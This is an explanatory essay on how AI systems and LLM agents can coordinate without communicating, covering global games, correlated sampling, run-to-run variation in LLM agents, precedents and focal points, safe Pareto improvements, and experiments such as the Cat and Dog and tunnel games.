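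Now let each player read θ with a small independent error, and let θ be roughly equally likely to take any value over a wide range. The two equilibria between 0 and 1 give way to a single policy, as the following steps show:

1. A player who reads a value below 0 stays out.
2. A player who reads a value just above 0 thinks it about as likely as not that the other player's reading is lower, and so below 0 or very close to it. The other player therefore stays out with a probability of nearly one half. Investing earns about θ − ½ on average, which is negative, so this player stays out too.
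3. The same reasoning applies to a slightly higher reading, then to the next, and so on up to ½.
4. From the other end, a player who reads a value above 1 invests. A player just below 1 expects the other to invest at least about half the time and so invests as well, and this continues down to ½.

Both players therefore invest above ½ and stay out below it. The reasoning resembles the chain of observations in the previous section, but here the payoffs force different actions at the two ends, and the steps from each end meet in the middle.

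Carlsson and van Damme proved the general result for games with two players and two actions. As the errors shrink towards zero, players reason their way to the risk-dominant choice. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. Morris and Shin (2000) add in *Global Games* that a unique solution is common in such games when an action becomes more attractive as more players take it.

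Such caution can lower players' earnings substantially while producing hardly any mismatches, so a count of mismatches would barely show the loss. If θ is 0.4, both players would gain 0.4 by investing together, but both stay out, even if their readings agree to three decimal places. If θ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, players who always invested would earn ½ each on average. Players with a threshold of ½ earn ⅜, a quarter less.

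The result depends on the possibility that θ is extreme enough to make one action best for a player whatever the other does. Lecture notes from the University of Milano-Bicocca describe this as a "grain of doubt" about the other player that has large consequences however small the errors are. The result also depends on how much information about θ the players already share. According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, a sufficiently precise common forecast of θ can restore multiple equilibria. Even when only one equilibrium remains, the forecast can move its threshold anywhere between 0 and 1.

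An operator who runs both systems can avoid the loss by rewarding each of them with the sum of the two payoffs. A system that reads exactly the threshold value expects its partner to invest half the time. If the system invests, the total is 2θ when its partner also invests and θ − 1 when its partner stays out. If the system stays out, the corresponding totals are θ − 1 and 0. Investing therefore raises the total by θ on average, so it is better whenever θ is above 0, which is exactly when the pair gains from investing. Players in the original game are cautious because each ignores the loss it causes the other by staying out.

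### When a policy chooses at random

All these figures depend on each system responding the same way every time it gets the same input, which LLM agents often don't do. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that designs that depend on fixed behaviour from every part hold only on average when the parts are LLM agents.

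Suppose A's policy gives the north door a probability of 0.7, and B's policy, after a slightly different observation, gives it 0.6. If the robots choose independently, both go north with probability 0.42 and both go south with probability 0.12, so they meet 54% of the time. Most of the mismatch comes from the independent random choices, because two identical robots that each went north with probability 0.7 would still meet only 58% of the time. Twenty such robots would all meet about once in 1,250 attempts.

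The robots can meet much more often if they share a source of random numbers, such as a list the operator loaded into both. Each robot takes the next number between 0 and 1 from the list and goes north if the number is below its own probability of going north. They go to different doors only when the number is between 0.6 and 0.7, so they meet 90% of the time. If each robot instead takes its most likely action, both go north and they always meet.

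| How the robots choose | A north 70%, B north 60% | A north 51%, B north 49% |
|---|---|---|
| Independently at random | 54% meet | 50% meet |
| With a shared random number | 90% meet | 98% meet |
| Each takes its likeliest action | 100% meet | 0% meet |

The last column shows the weakness of taking the most likely action. The two policies have almost the same probabilities, but these fall on opposite sides of one half, so the robots never meet. Even if a probability changes gradually, the action switches abruptly when the probability crosses one half.

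Shared random numbers avoid this sudden failure, but robots that respond to the score still sometimes mismatch. Suppose the probability of going south rises evenly from 0 to 1 along the 0-to-99 scale. With shared random numbers, the robots' overall mismatch rate is 0.5%, the same as with one fixed switch point, because each random number in effect picks a switch point for both robots. The mismatches are spread across the scale instead of all occurring at one score, which helps if the robots face the same borderline score repeatedly.

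With more than two actions, the robots need a better method than dividing the range from 0 to 1 into intervals. Suppose that A chooses evenly among doors 1 to 10 and B chooses evenly among doors 2 to 11. If each robot assigns its doors to ten equal intervals in order, B chooses door 2 whenever A chooses door 1, door 3 whenever A chooses door 2, and so on, so they never meet even though they have nine doors in common.

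The problem of matching as often as possible in this situation is called correlated sampling. Its standard solution works with a shared list of random pairs, each containing an action and a number between 0 and 1. Each system goes down the list and takes the first action whose number is below the probability that its own policy gives to that action. Let *d* be the total variation distance between the two policies, which is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities for each action. For the robots with 0.7 and 0.6, the differences are 0.1 for north and 0.1 for south, so *d* is 0.1. The method guarantees that two systems match with a probability of at least

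(1 − *d*)/(1 + *d*)

which is about 82% when *d* is 0.1. To see why, consider the first pair on the list that at least one of the systems accepts. The chance that both accept it is the overlap between their probabilities, 1 − *d*, divided by the total that the two policies cover between them, 1 + *d*. The robots with eleven doors achieve exactly this 82%.

*The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues, 2016) credits the method to Holenstein, with close variants by Broder and by Kleinberg and Tardos, and proves that no method can give a better guarantee for all pairs of policies at a given distance. The 90% in the two-door example does not contradict this, because listing only two actions in a fixed order never causes extra mismatches. *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019), a survey, explains that someone who knows both policies can always reach the higher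 figure, 1 − *d*. The guarantee is lower here because each system knows only its own policy.

*Stability is Stable* (2023) lists as an open question whether systems can carry out the method efficiently, which matters when the possible actions include every text an LLM could write. The method also requires both robots to have the same list. *Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness* (2014) studies the range between a fully shared source of randomness and two private ones. If each random bit had a 5% chance of differing between the robots, a ten-bit number would be identical for both only 60% of the time.

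A shared list of random numbers would probably help two LLM agents less if they reason at length before acting. The agents use each number to pick one piece of text, and once their texts differ, they no longer use the same number for the same choice.

### How repeatable LLM agents are

Some models are more repeatable than others at temperature 0. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini gave different outputs to identical prompts about a quarter of the time at that setting. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights, did so less than a tenth of the time.

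Near ties help explain the variation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how a difference in the last digits of a calculation can change which of two pieces of text scores higher when their scores are almost equal. This is the 51-to-49 example again, with a rounding error instead of a different observation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding errors noticeably shift probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affect those near 0 or 1.

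Rounding differences can come from reusing stored work as well as from the grouping of requests on a busy server, which the first section described. The experiments in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone, one after another. Outputs were identical when the server computed everything afresh, but could differ when it reused stored work from an earlier request. Two copies of a model with the same prompt may therefore act differently because only one of them had such work to reuse.

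Agents have more opportunities to diverge than models that give a single answer, because each action changes what they see next. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, propose a measure that accounts for this. It compares the actions of two runs that start from the same state, scoring each step 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they are contradictory and 0.5 for anything in between. Requests that are worded differently but do the same thing count as equivalent. The total is the sum of these scores, with later steps given less weight.

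Several studies from 2026 measured how much agents vary between identical runs. The results also apply to copies of one model, since two copies that get the same observation and choose independently match as often as two runs of a single copy. The studies did not measure coordination, because the agents had no partner and no reason to prefer an action that a copy would also choose.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. At each step, a model could search for documents, retrieve one or submit its answer. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total.

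| Model | Different action sequences in ten runs, on average |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 |

The runs often diverged early. Pairs of Llama runs agreed 38% of the time at the first step and 13% by the third, whereas pairs of Claude runs still agreed 74% of the time at the second. In a smaller test at temperature 0, with twenty questions and five runs each, Claude and Gemini averaged 1.0 distinct sequence per question, GPT-5 averaged 1.4 and Llama 2.3. So turning off random selection made some but not all agents repeatable on short tasks.

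Setting the temperature to 0 seems to help less on longer tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each combination of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times. The share of problems an agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs, and temperature 0 did not remove the variation.

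One agent solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run but only 15.5% in every one of five runs. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

Newer models are not clearly more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested fifteen models, including some released in spring 2026, and found that smaller models were often at least as repeatable as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. That may be harmless for an agent working alone, but two robots that check both doors in different orders may miss each other.

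In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) compared the tools that agents used across repeated runs, and the inputs they gave those tools. Six models attempted each of nineteen office tasks ten times at temperature 1.0, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the inputs. The inputs were less similar when the request was vague (0.52) than when it was clear (0.72). Fewer than 5% of the final messages were identical.

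Yagubyan describes the variation in details as benign because it did not predict whether an agent would complete its task. But those details may matter most for coordination. One task was to find a free hour in the calendar on 3 March and book a meeting with a colleague, Eve. Two agents can both complete this task with the same sequence of tools, even if one books ten o'clock and the other books two o'clock. If they were acting for two people who had to meet, those people would arrive four hours apart.

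## What makes two observations similar

"Act the same way on similar observations" means little until someone specifies which observations count as similar, since any two are alike in some respects and different in others. Orders for parcels 4071 and 4072 differ by one digit, but the parcels may go to opposite ends of the building. "Please bring the parcel" looks quite different from its German translation but has the same meaning. Two systems can each apply their own standard of similarity consistently and still fail to coordinate, so their standards need to agree at least on the cases they encounter.

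### Following a precedent

People who can't talk to each other often coordinate by doing what worked last time. If two friends met at a café yesterday and have to find each other again today, both will probably go back to the café. David Lewis built his theory of convention on this habit in *Convention* (1969), and according to *Convention for One* (2026), his account is still arguably the received view in philosophy. But Lewis also noted, in a passage quoted in *The Ambiguity of Precedent* (2012), that people usually face a new problem that is only analogous to the old one, and that there may be more than one analogy.

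His example is a telephone call. Yesterday Ann rang Ben, the line went dead, and Ann rang back. Today Ben rings Ann and the line goes dead again. Ann could follow the precedent by ringing back, since she did that yesterday, or by waiting, since yesterday the original caller rang back.

| | Ben thinks: "Ann rings back" | Ben thinks: "the caller rings back" |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann thinks: "Ann rings back"** | Ann rings, Ben waits | Both ring, and both lines are busy |
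| **Ann thinks: "the caller rings back"** | Both wait | Ben rings, Ann waits |

Both want to do the same as yesterday, but "the same" has two meanings. Choosing between those meanings is also a coordination problem, and as with the two doors, two of the four possible combinations of choices match.

Many more analogies fit yesterday's call, including "the person whose name comes first in the alphabet rings back" and "the taller person rings back". Lewis argues that precedents are useful only because people happen to notice the same few analogies and ignore the rest. We call the ones we notice natural and the others artificial, but on this account the difference depends on who is noticing. Two AI systems from different developers may not treat the same analogies as natural.

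Lewis describes two things that reduce the ambiguity. The first is a closer resemblance to the precedent. If Ann had also made today's call, she would ring back under either analogy. The second is having more precedents. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, local calls used to end without warning after three minutes, and the residents settled on the rule that the original caller rings back. Anyone who has seen this happen many times, with different callers, can rule out "Ann rings back". Varied examples could also reduce the ambiguity for a system that learns from examples, as long as they vary in the features that shouldn't matter.

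Even a system that works alone needs to judge similarity consistently. *Convention for One* argues that a single person can have conventions, which coordinate their past and future selves. A robot that shelves a vase under "fragile" on Monday has to look under "fragile" on Friday, even if Friday's order describes the vase as "breakable".

For Lewis, a precedent is one kind of focal point. Yesterday's café stands out because the friends met there. An option can also stand out for other reasons, and it doesn't have to be good. If all that matters is pulling the same lever, players can coordinate on the one broken lever in a row of working ones. Coordination is harder when different options stand out for different reasons, because the players must then all weigh those reasons in the same way.

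Hayler, Chirra and colleagues built a game around this conflict in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026). Five LLMs each wrote programs that had to choose the same lever as a partner's program. One lever had the highest payoff, 1.01, and another had a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the highest payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either habit would have worked well if every model had shared it.

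### Four kinds of similarity

We can use the chain argument to test any proposed standard of similarity. Two robots need to act the same way on observations that a single situation can produce, so a good standard counts those observations as similar. It should also leave the robots free to act differently when the situations themselves differ. Four standards come up often, and all have weaknesses.

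The simplest measure of similarity is numerical closeness. It suits the congestion scores in the previous section, because a small sensor error moves a score by a small amount. But closeness depends on what the numbers measure and how much weight each one gets. Suppose each robot observes the length of the queue and its own battery level in per cent. Robot A observes (10, 80) and robot B observes (11, 20). Both are looking at the same short queue, but the straight-line distance between their observations is about 60. The distance between (10, 80) and (30, 80) is only 20, although one queue is three times as long as the other. A policy that treated nearby points alike would therefore be more sensitive to the battery than to the queue. Compass headings have a different problem, since 359° and 1° point in almost the same direction but differ numerically by 358.

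Closeness also creates chains, so a robot that always treats close scores alike must treat every score on the scale alike.

Structural identity avoids this problem. Two situations are structurally identical if they differ only in the names of things. Suppose robot A's map numbers two doors 1 and 2, and robot B's map numbers them the other way round. If both robots follow the rule "go to door 1", they never meet. But if meeting at one door earns 2 points and meeting at the other earns 1, both can ignore the numbers and go to the door that earns more. Exact structural identity doesn't produce chains, because if one situation has the same structure as a second, and the second as a third, all three have the same structure. The situations therefore fall into separate groups, and a robot can respond differently to each group. The training method other-play is based on this kind of similarity.

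Structure can't help when the options are interchangeable. Hayler and colleagues tested models in a game where two copies of a model try to pick the same one of five equally good levers in each of ten rounds. Each copy sees the levers in its own random order, so in the first round they can't expect to match more than one time in five. Their first match sets a precedent, and each copy can then repeat its choice. Agents that picked at random until they matched and then stuck with that lever would match in 6.4 of the ten rounds on average. Copies of GPT-5.2 matched in 7.2 and copies of Grok 4.1 Fast in 6.1.

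A third standard is whether two observations have the same content, even in different words or languages. A policy that depends on spelling or word order can act differently on two such observations. For example, a robot might break ties by choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Cat comes before dog in English, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). A robot that reads English and another that reads German would apply the same rule to the same content but choose different animals. Small differences in content can also add up. "Bring it at once" differs only a little from "bring it soon", which differs only a little from "bring it when you can", but the first and last are quite different orders.

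Finally, we could count two situations as similar if they call for the same action. Smoke near the south door and a broken lock on that door are different events, but both are good reasons to use the north door. This may be the only similarity that matters for a robot working alone, but it is often circular when two robots have to coordinate. If both doors work, the right door is whichever one the partner will choose, and the standard of similarity was supposed to help the robots work that out. The requirement to act the same way on similar observations would then amount to "take the right action", without helping either robot identify that action.

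### A bargain that depends on consistency

Most work on coordination implicitly assumes consistency. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) makes the assumption explicit and uses structural identity as its standard for similarity. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off, even if nobody can predict how the original game would have gone.

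In the main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want an empty desert that turns out to contain oil. Each country leaves the decision to a representative, Alice or Bob, who can demand the desert or refrain. Each can also raise an army or send only a political leader. A country without an army is at the mercy of one with an army, so by default both raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they go to war.

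The countries can do better by agreeing to change their representatives' instructions. Each tells its representative not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of demands between the leaders as if it were as bad as a war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one, since otherwise either country could cheat by sending its army. With payoffs chosen for illustration, the game looks like this (Aliceland's payoff comes first):

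| | With armies | Without armies: what the representatives count | Without armies: what the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Alice demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bob demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The first two columns are identical, so the representatives face the same game as before under new names. If they play it the same way, the countries get exactly what they would have got with armies, except that a harmless clash of demands replaces every war. Neither country can end up worse off, and neither needs to know how likely war was.

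This conclusion depends on the premise that representatives play isomorphic games isomorphically. Two games are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs. In symbols, there must be a positive number λᵢ and a constant *c*ᵢ for each player *i* such that

*u*ᵢ(*a*) = λᵢ *u*′ᵢ(Φ(*a*)) + *c*ᵢ

for every combination of actions *a*, where *u*ᵢ and *u*′ᵢ are the player's payoffs in the two games and Φ translates the actions of one game into those of the other. In the example, Φ turns "demand with an army" into "demand with a leader", and the payoffs need no rescaling.

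We can use probabilities to show what goes wrong without the premise. Suppose that with armies there is a 10% chance of war, a 10% chance that only Alice demands and an 80% chance that only Bob does. Aliceland's expected payoff is then −0.3 and Bobbesia's is 1.1. If the representatives play the new game in the same way, the expected payoffs rise to 0.3 and 1.7, a gain of 0.6 each. But the new names might change how they play. Perhaps Bob is bold with an army and timid without one, so the chance that only Alice demands becomes 80% and the chance that only Bob does becomes 10%. Bobbesia's expected payoff is then 0.3, below the 1.1 it had with armies. The countries still avoid war because they have no armies, but the improvement is no longer safe for Bobbesia.

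The premise doesn't require Alice and Bob to coordinate well. To show that such representatives could exist, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each has a book with one game on each page and a recommended action for it. No two pages contain isomorphic games. To play any game, a representative removes the actions that are always worse than some other action, finds the page with the same structure and translates the recommendation back. Alice's and Bob's books may give clashing recommendations, but they then clash in the same way in every game with that structure, and the countries need only this regularity.

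The premise has limits when renaming a game's actions can leave the game unchanged. Rock–paper–scissors, for example, is unchanged if both players replace rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. Under that translation, anyone who plays rock would also have to play paper, which is impossible. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that play in two isomorphic games corresponds under at least one translation. A robot choosing between two equally good doors could then go north under one set of names and south under another without violating the premise.

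Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the objection that focal points depend on names and context, which their premise ignores. They reply that relevant context should be part of the game's description, so games with different contexts would no longer count as the same, or that one would have to translate the context along with the actions. They then assume there is no such context, which is reasonable for a theorem but leaves open whether real representatives would ignore the difference between an army and a leader.

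A later version of the idea needs an even broader notion of similarity. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) considers two countries disputing a sea route. The countries play a "token" game by writing down their moves, and they commit in advance to carry out a particular real outcome, or a lottery between real outcomes, for each result. They do this instead of giving their representatives new goals, which are hard to verify. The token game is meant to replace every payoff *v* with 0.6*v* + 2, so that 5 stays 5, 2 becomes 3.2, 0 becomes 2 and −10 becomes −4. The players must treat the token game as the same as the original, although most of the payoffs have changed.

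The published table contains −5.5 where the formula gives −4. The error is easy to fix, but with the printed number the two games are not isomorphic, so the guarantee doesn't apply. In the original game, players who choose at random in equilibrium send their navies 23% of the time, but with the printed number they would do so 19% of the time. Games with nearly the same structure may often be good enough in practice, but the proof covers only games with exactly the same structure.

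### The Cat and Dog game

Hayler and colleagues tested whether LLMs play the same game in the same way under different names. They used a short game from earlier research, in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with a wall between her and Bob. Alice acts first, and Bob acts next unless she ends the game. The two players share all rewards.

| Player | Action | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | End the game | 1 |
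| Alice | Remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
| Alice | Turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off | 0 |
| Bob | Name the right animal | 10 |
| Bob | Name the wrong animal | −10 |
| Bob | Decline to guess | 0.5 |

If Alice removes the wall, Bob can name the animal with certainty and the pair scores 5. If she uses the light instead, they score 10 if Bob guesses correctly and lose 10 if he guesses wrong. But "on" could mean cat or dog, and they have had no chance to agree on which. If Bob reads the light as Alice intends with probability *p*, guessing scores an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. This is more than 5 only if *p* is above 0.75. If both meanings are equally likely, the average is 0.

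Bob also has a threshold, since guessing beats the 0.5 points he gets for declining only if he is more than 52.5% sure what the light means. A cautious Bob who sees an unexplained light should decline, which leaves the pair with 0.5 points. So Alice should remove the wall if they haven't agreed on a code.

Most of the models did not reliably play this way, although they were instructed to aim to do well with independent partners. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, even though it wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning. This worked when its partner was another Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog.

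Hayler and colleagues also put some models in the same position a hundred times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned on the light whether they saw a cat or a dog, so Bob could not learn from the light which animal they had seen. Their consistency was a mistake here because Bob needed them to act differently on the two observations. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution. They removed the wall when playing Alice, and declined to guess when they saw a signal as Bob.

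In another version, five LLMs wrote complete programs for both roles. Each program worked almost perfectly with itself, but the scores were very different when one program played Alice and another played Bob:

| Model that wrote the program | Program paired with itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
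| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

The figures in the third column are rough because they rest on only three pairs of programs for each model, but the safe 5 points would have beaten every score in the last column. Many of the programs relied on order, pairing the first item with the first, but they differed in which item they put first. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so the light meant cat. Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, so darkness meant cat.

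Newer models have not consistently solved the problem. This table gives the share of games in which Alice removed the wall, at three settings for how much the model reasons before it answers:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Reasoning helped all three, and helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal, but it hurt the smaller GPT-5 mini, whose average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort. According to Hayler and colleagues, more reasoning made small models more likely to reason as if a shared convention existed when none did. General ability is a poor guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. But in a small later test, Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all twenty of its games as Alice, unlike its predecessor.

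In part of the later test, Hayler and colleagues gave four models precedents, which were worked examples of successful coordination in three other games, and then had them play Cat and Dog. Across all pairings, the average score was 3.3 without the examples and 4.3 with them. With five games per pairing, this difference could easily be chance, and both averages are below the safe score. Lewis's point about analogies may help explain why the examples did not help more. In one example the players built up a code by using signals over many rounds, and in another they took a safe option because they had no code. Cat and Dog resembles the first game in its signals and the second in its payoffs, so a model could reasonably follow either precedent.

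### New names and another language

Hayler and colleagues then changed the description of the game without changing its structure. In one version, Alice chose between a red light and a blue light instead of on and off. In another, the whole text was in German, as might happen if two agents read the same website in different languages. A model that responded only to structure would have played every version the same way.

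With red and blue lights, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point instead, and the German text strengthened this tendency. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and GPT-5 mini kept sending uninformative signals in every version.

Hayler and colleagues conclude that wording influences the models arbitrarily. That seems right for Qwen3-14B, since ending the game for 1 point is worse than removing the wall for 5, whatever the colour of the lights. The change in the GPT models is easier to defend. "On" stands out from "off" in a way that red does not stand out from blue, so a partner is perhaps less likely to guess the meaning of a coloured light. The results still count against relying on the premise behind safe Pareto improvements, because at least some of these models would not play a renamed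 game as they had played the original.

Attention to names can also help. Another game had two codes worth 10 points each and a safe option worth 8. Programs by different models averaged 9.5 because nearly all of them paired the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2 in order. A method that ignored names would have had to take the safe option. But when only the reverse pairing earned the full 10, the average fell to 6.5 because some programs switched to it for the higher payoff while others kept the alphabetical pairing.

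In a game about resemblance between cards, one player sees which of the partner's cards is the target and has to indicate it by showing a card of its own. The natural hint is often a card with the same number or letter, though in some deals it shares nothing with the target. Four models from different developers, paired with one another and choosing each action themselves, did about as well as the best specialised methods. So LLMs share some natural analogies, probably because they learned from similar text. They can't use such an analogy in Cat and Dog, because the light resembles neither animal.

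### When the partner is a copy

A model told that its partner is a copy should have an advantage in Cat and Dog. If it has a stable interpretation of what the light naturally means, its copy has the same one, and together they can score 10. Hayler and colleagues therefore added to the instructions that the other player was an identical instance of the same model.

The note made the results worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In the rest, it turned on the light whichever animal it saw. If Bob guesses whenever he sees that light, he is right half the time, so the average score is about 0.25. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think saw a dog, they removed the wall about half the time, down from more than 95%. In Bob's role, these models also became more likely to guess. They acted as if they shared a code with their copies, although they didn't.

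Sinishaw and colleagues found that two strong models did well after a similar message about their partners. One difference is that copies in Cat and Dog can't succeed just by making the same choice. Alice sees an animal and chooses a signal, while Bob sees a signal and chooses an animal. Their observations aren't similar in any of the four ways, so a model that treats similar observations alike could still use one code as Alice and another as Bob. To succeed, Bob has to work out which signal he would have chosen in Alice's place, and Alice has to reliably choose the same signal for a given animal.

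Hayler and colleagues caution that a model may fail this game because it is poor at working out how its partner will read a signal, or because it doesn't notice that there is no shared convention. They think both contribute, but their experiments can't separate the two. The 5% figure also comes from a single wording of the note. A different wording might well have produced a different number, since changing the name of a light was enough to alter how these models played.

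## When identical behaviour prevents coordination

The argument's first premise, that systems succeed only if their actions match, holds for two robots meeting at a door but not for many other tasks. If the same two robots have two parcels to deliver and both take the first parcel on the list, the second stays on the shelf.

Whether two actions count as the same also depends on how we describe them. Suppose the robots approach each other in an east-west corridor and both keep right. Robot A, heading east, moves to the south side, and Robot B, heading west, moves to the north side. They follow the same rule, move to opposite sides and pass safely. If both had moved to the south side, they would have collided. "Keep right" works because the robots face opposite ways and each has that information. Two robots in front of a shelf have no such difference to use unless someone supplies one.

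### Actions that fit together

To coordinate, systems therefore need actions that fit together in every situation, and in some tasks that means acting differently from each other. In the earlier notation, *f*(*a*) and *g*(*b*) must work together whenever the same situation can produce both *a* and *b*.

Much of the chain argument still holds when the robots must act differently. Suppose they must guard different doors, and each counts the queue with an error of at most one. If A goes north at a count of ten, B must go south at eleven, so A must go north at twelve, and so on. A goes north and B goes south along the whole chain. Each robot must still act the same way on similar observations, although the two act differently from each other.

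A third door loosens the requirement. If the robots only need to guard different doors and B always guards the middle one, A can go north when the queue is short and south when it is long. A can set the cutoff at any length, and can even miscount the queue, without clashing with B. This works only if A can rely on B to stay in the middle. The robots need to be predictable enough to avoid a clash, and they need a shared way of deciding who takes which role.

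### Why copies cannot break a tie

Two copies of a deterministic program that receive identical inputs cannot divide two parcels between them, because both reach for the same one. If their surroundings treat them alike, both then observe the same failure and respond to it in the same way. This repeats after every attempt, so they never choose different parcels, however sophisticated the program is.

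Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two Waymo self-driving cars at a narrow passage, where each car hesitates and tries to let the other through. This caution works well with human drivers, who usually take the offer and go, but two equally cautious cars can wait for a long time. Real cars never have exactly the same input, and the small differences could break the tie. But a policy that acts the same way on similar observations, which helps the robots meet at a door, ignores those differences and keeps the cars stuck.

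The simplest remedy is for an operator to assign roles in advance, for example by telling A to take the first parcel and B the second, but the operator must then know which systems will meet. Identifiers remove that requirement. If each robot knows both serial numbers, the rule "the lower number takes the first parcel" always works, even for robots that have never met. Both robots run the same rule on different inputs. The rule has to compare the two numbers. If it used only a robot's own number, as in "take the first parcel if your number is even", two robots with random numbers would clash half the time.

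Robots without identifiers can use private randomness. Each picks a parcel by tossing its own coin, and they try again if they clash. Each round has a one in two chance of breaking the tie, so the robots need two rounds on average, and the chance that they are still tied after ten is 1 in 1,024. The coins have to be separate because a shared list of random numbers, which helped the robots choose the same door, would make them clash every time here.

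### How aircraft choose opposite directions

Airliners solve this problem with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). One version, TCAS II, tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and instructs the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. If two aircraft at the same height both climb, they could still collide, so their instructions have to be complementary.

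The US Federal Aviation Administration's introduction to TCAS II explains how the two units arrange this. Usually one unit identifies the threat slightly before the other does:

1. The first unit works out whether climbing or descending would give more vertical separation, and chooses a direction.
2. It sends the other aircraft a message that rules out the same direction. If it has chosen to climb, the other aircraft must not climb.
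3. The second unit takes this restriction into account when it chooses, and so selects the opposite direction.
4. The units repeat their messages about once a second while the threat lasts, so one lost message does little harm.

Sometimes both units identify the threat at the same moment, and both may choose to climb before either has received a message. Each aircraft's transponder has a unique 24-bit address. When the units detect the clash, the one with the higher address reverses its choice and the other keeps its own. This works because both units have both addresses and exactly one is higher, even though the address doesn't depend on which aircraft is better placed to descend.

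This arrangement fails if a crew follows an instruction from another source instead. Over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002, TCAS told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb and the crew of a cargo aircraft to descend. An air traffic controller had told the airliner's crew to descend, and they obeyed him. Both aircraft descended and collided, and all 71 people on board died.

### LLM agents in a narrow tunnel

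Hayler and colleagues turned the Waymo standoff into a game. Two players start at opposite ends of a tunnel, a row of five tiles, and have to change places. The middle tile holds one player, and the others hold both. Each turn, the players simultaneously choose to move left, move right or stay. If both try to enter the middle tile, or to swap places across it, neither moves. They lose a point each turn until both have reached the other end.

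The quickest solution takes six turns. Both players advance to the edge of the middle tile, one waits there for two turns while the other comes through, and then the one who waited continues. They must therefore agree on who waits.

Five LLMs each wrote programs for both players. In the table, −5 is the best score, and a failure is a game that scored −20 or worse.

| Model that wrote the program | Program with its own partner | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models | Failures with other models |
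|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −5.0 | −5.0 | −17.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.3 | −5.7 | −13.3 | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.2 | −5.2 | −17.1 | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −36.8 | −36.8 | −26.9 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −5.0 | −68.3 | −34.8 | 31% |

The explanations that two of the models gave for their programs show how such failures arise. Claude Opus 4.5 decided that the player heading right should wait, and called this a natural convention. GPT-5.2 decided that the same player should go first. If a player using Claude's rule meets one using GPT-5.2's, both wait when Claude's player is heading right. When Claude's player is heading left, both try to enter the middle tile and neither moves. Both rules are clear and consistent, and either would work if both players followed it.

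Claude's programs also clashed with one another. Pairs from separate requests failed in 67% of games, even though every program worked perfectly with the partner written alongside it. As in the Cat and Dog game, this figure comes from only three pairs.

LLMs that chose each move as they went did better. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −5.6 and never failed in fifty games, and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged −8.9 and failed in 2%. Each copy could identify which player it was and react to what had just happened, so the two could act differently and recover from a clash.

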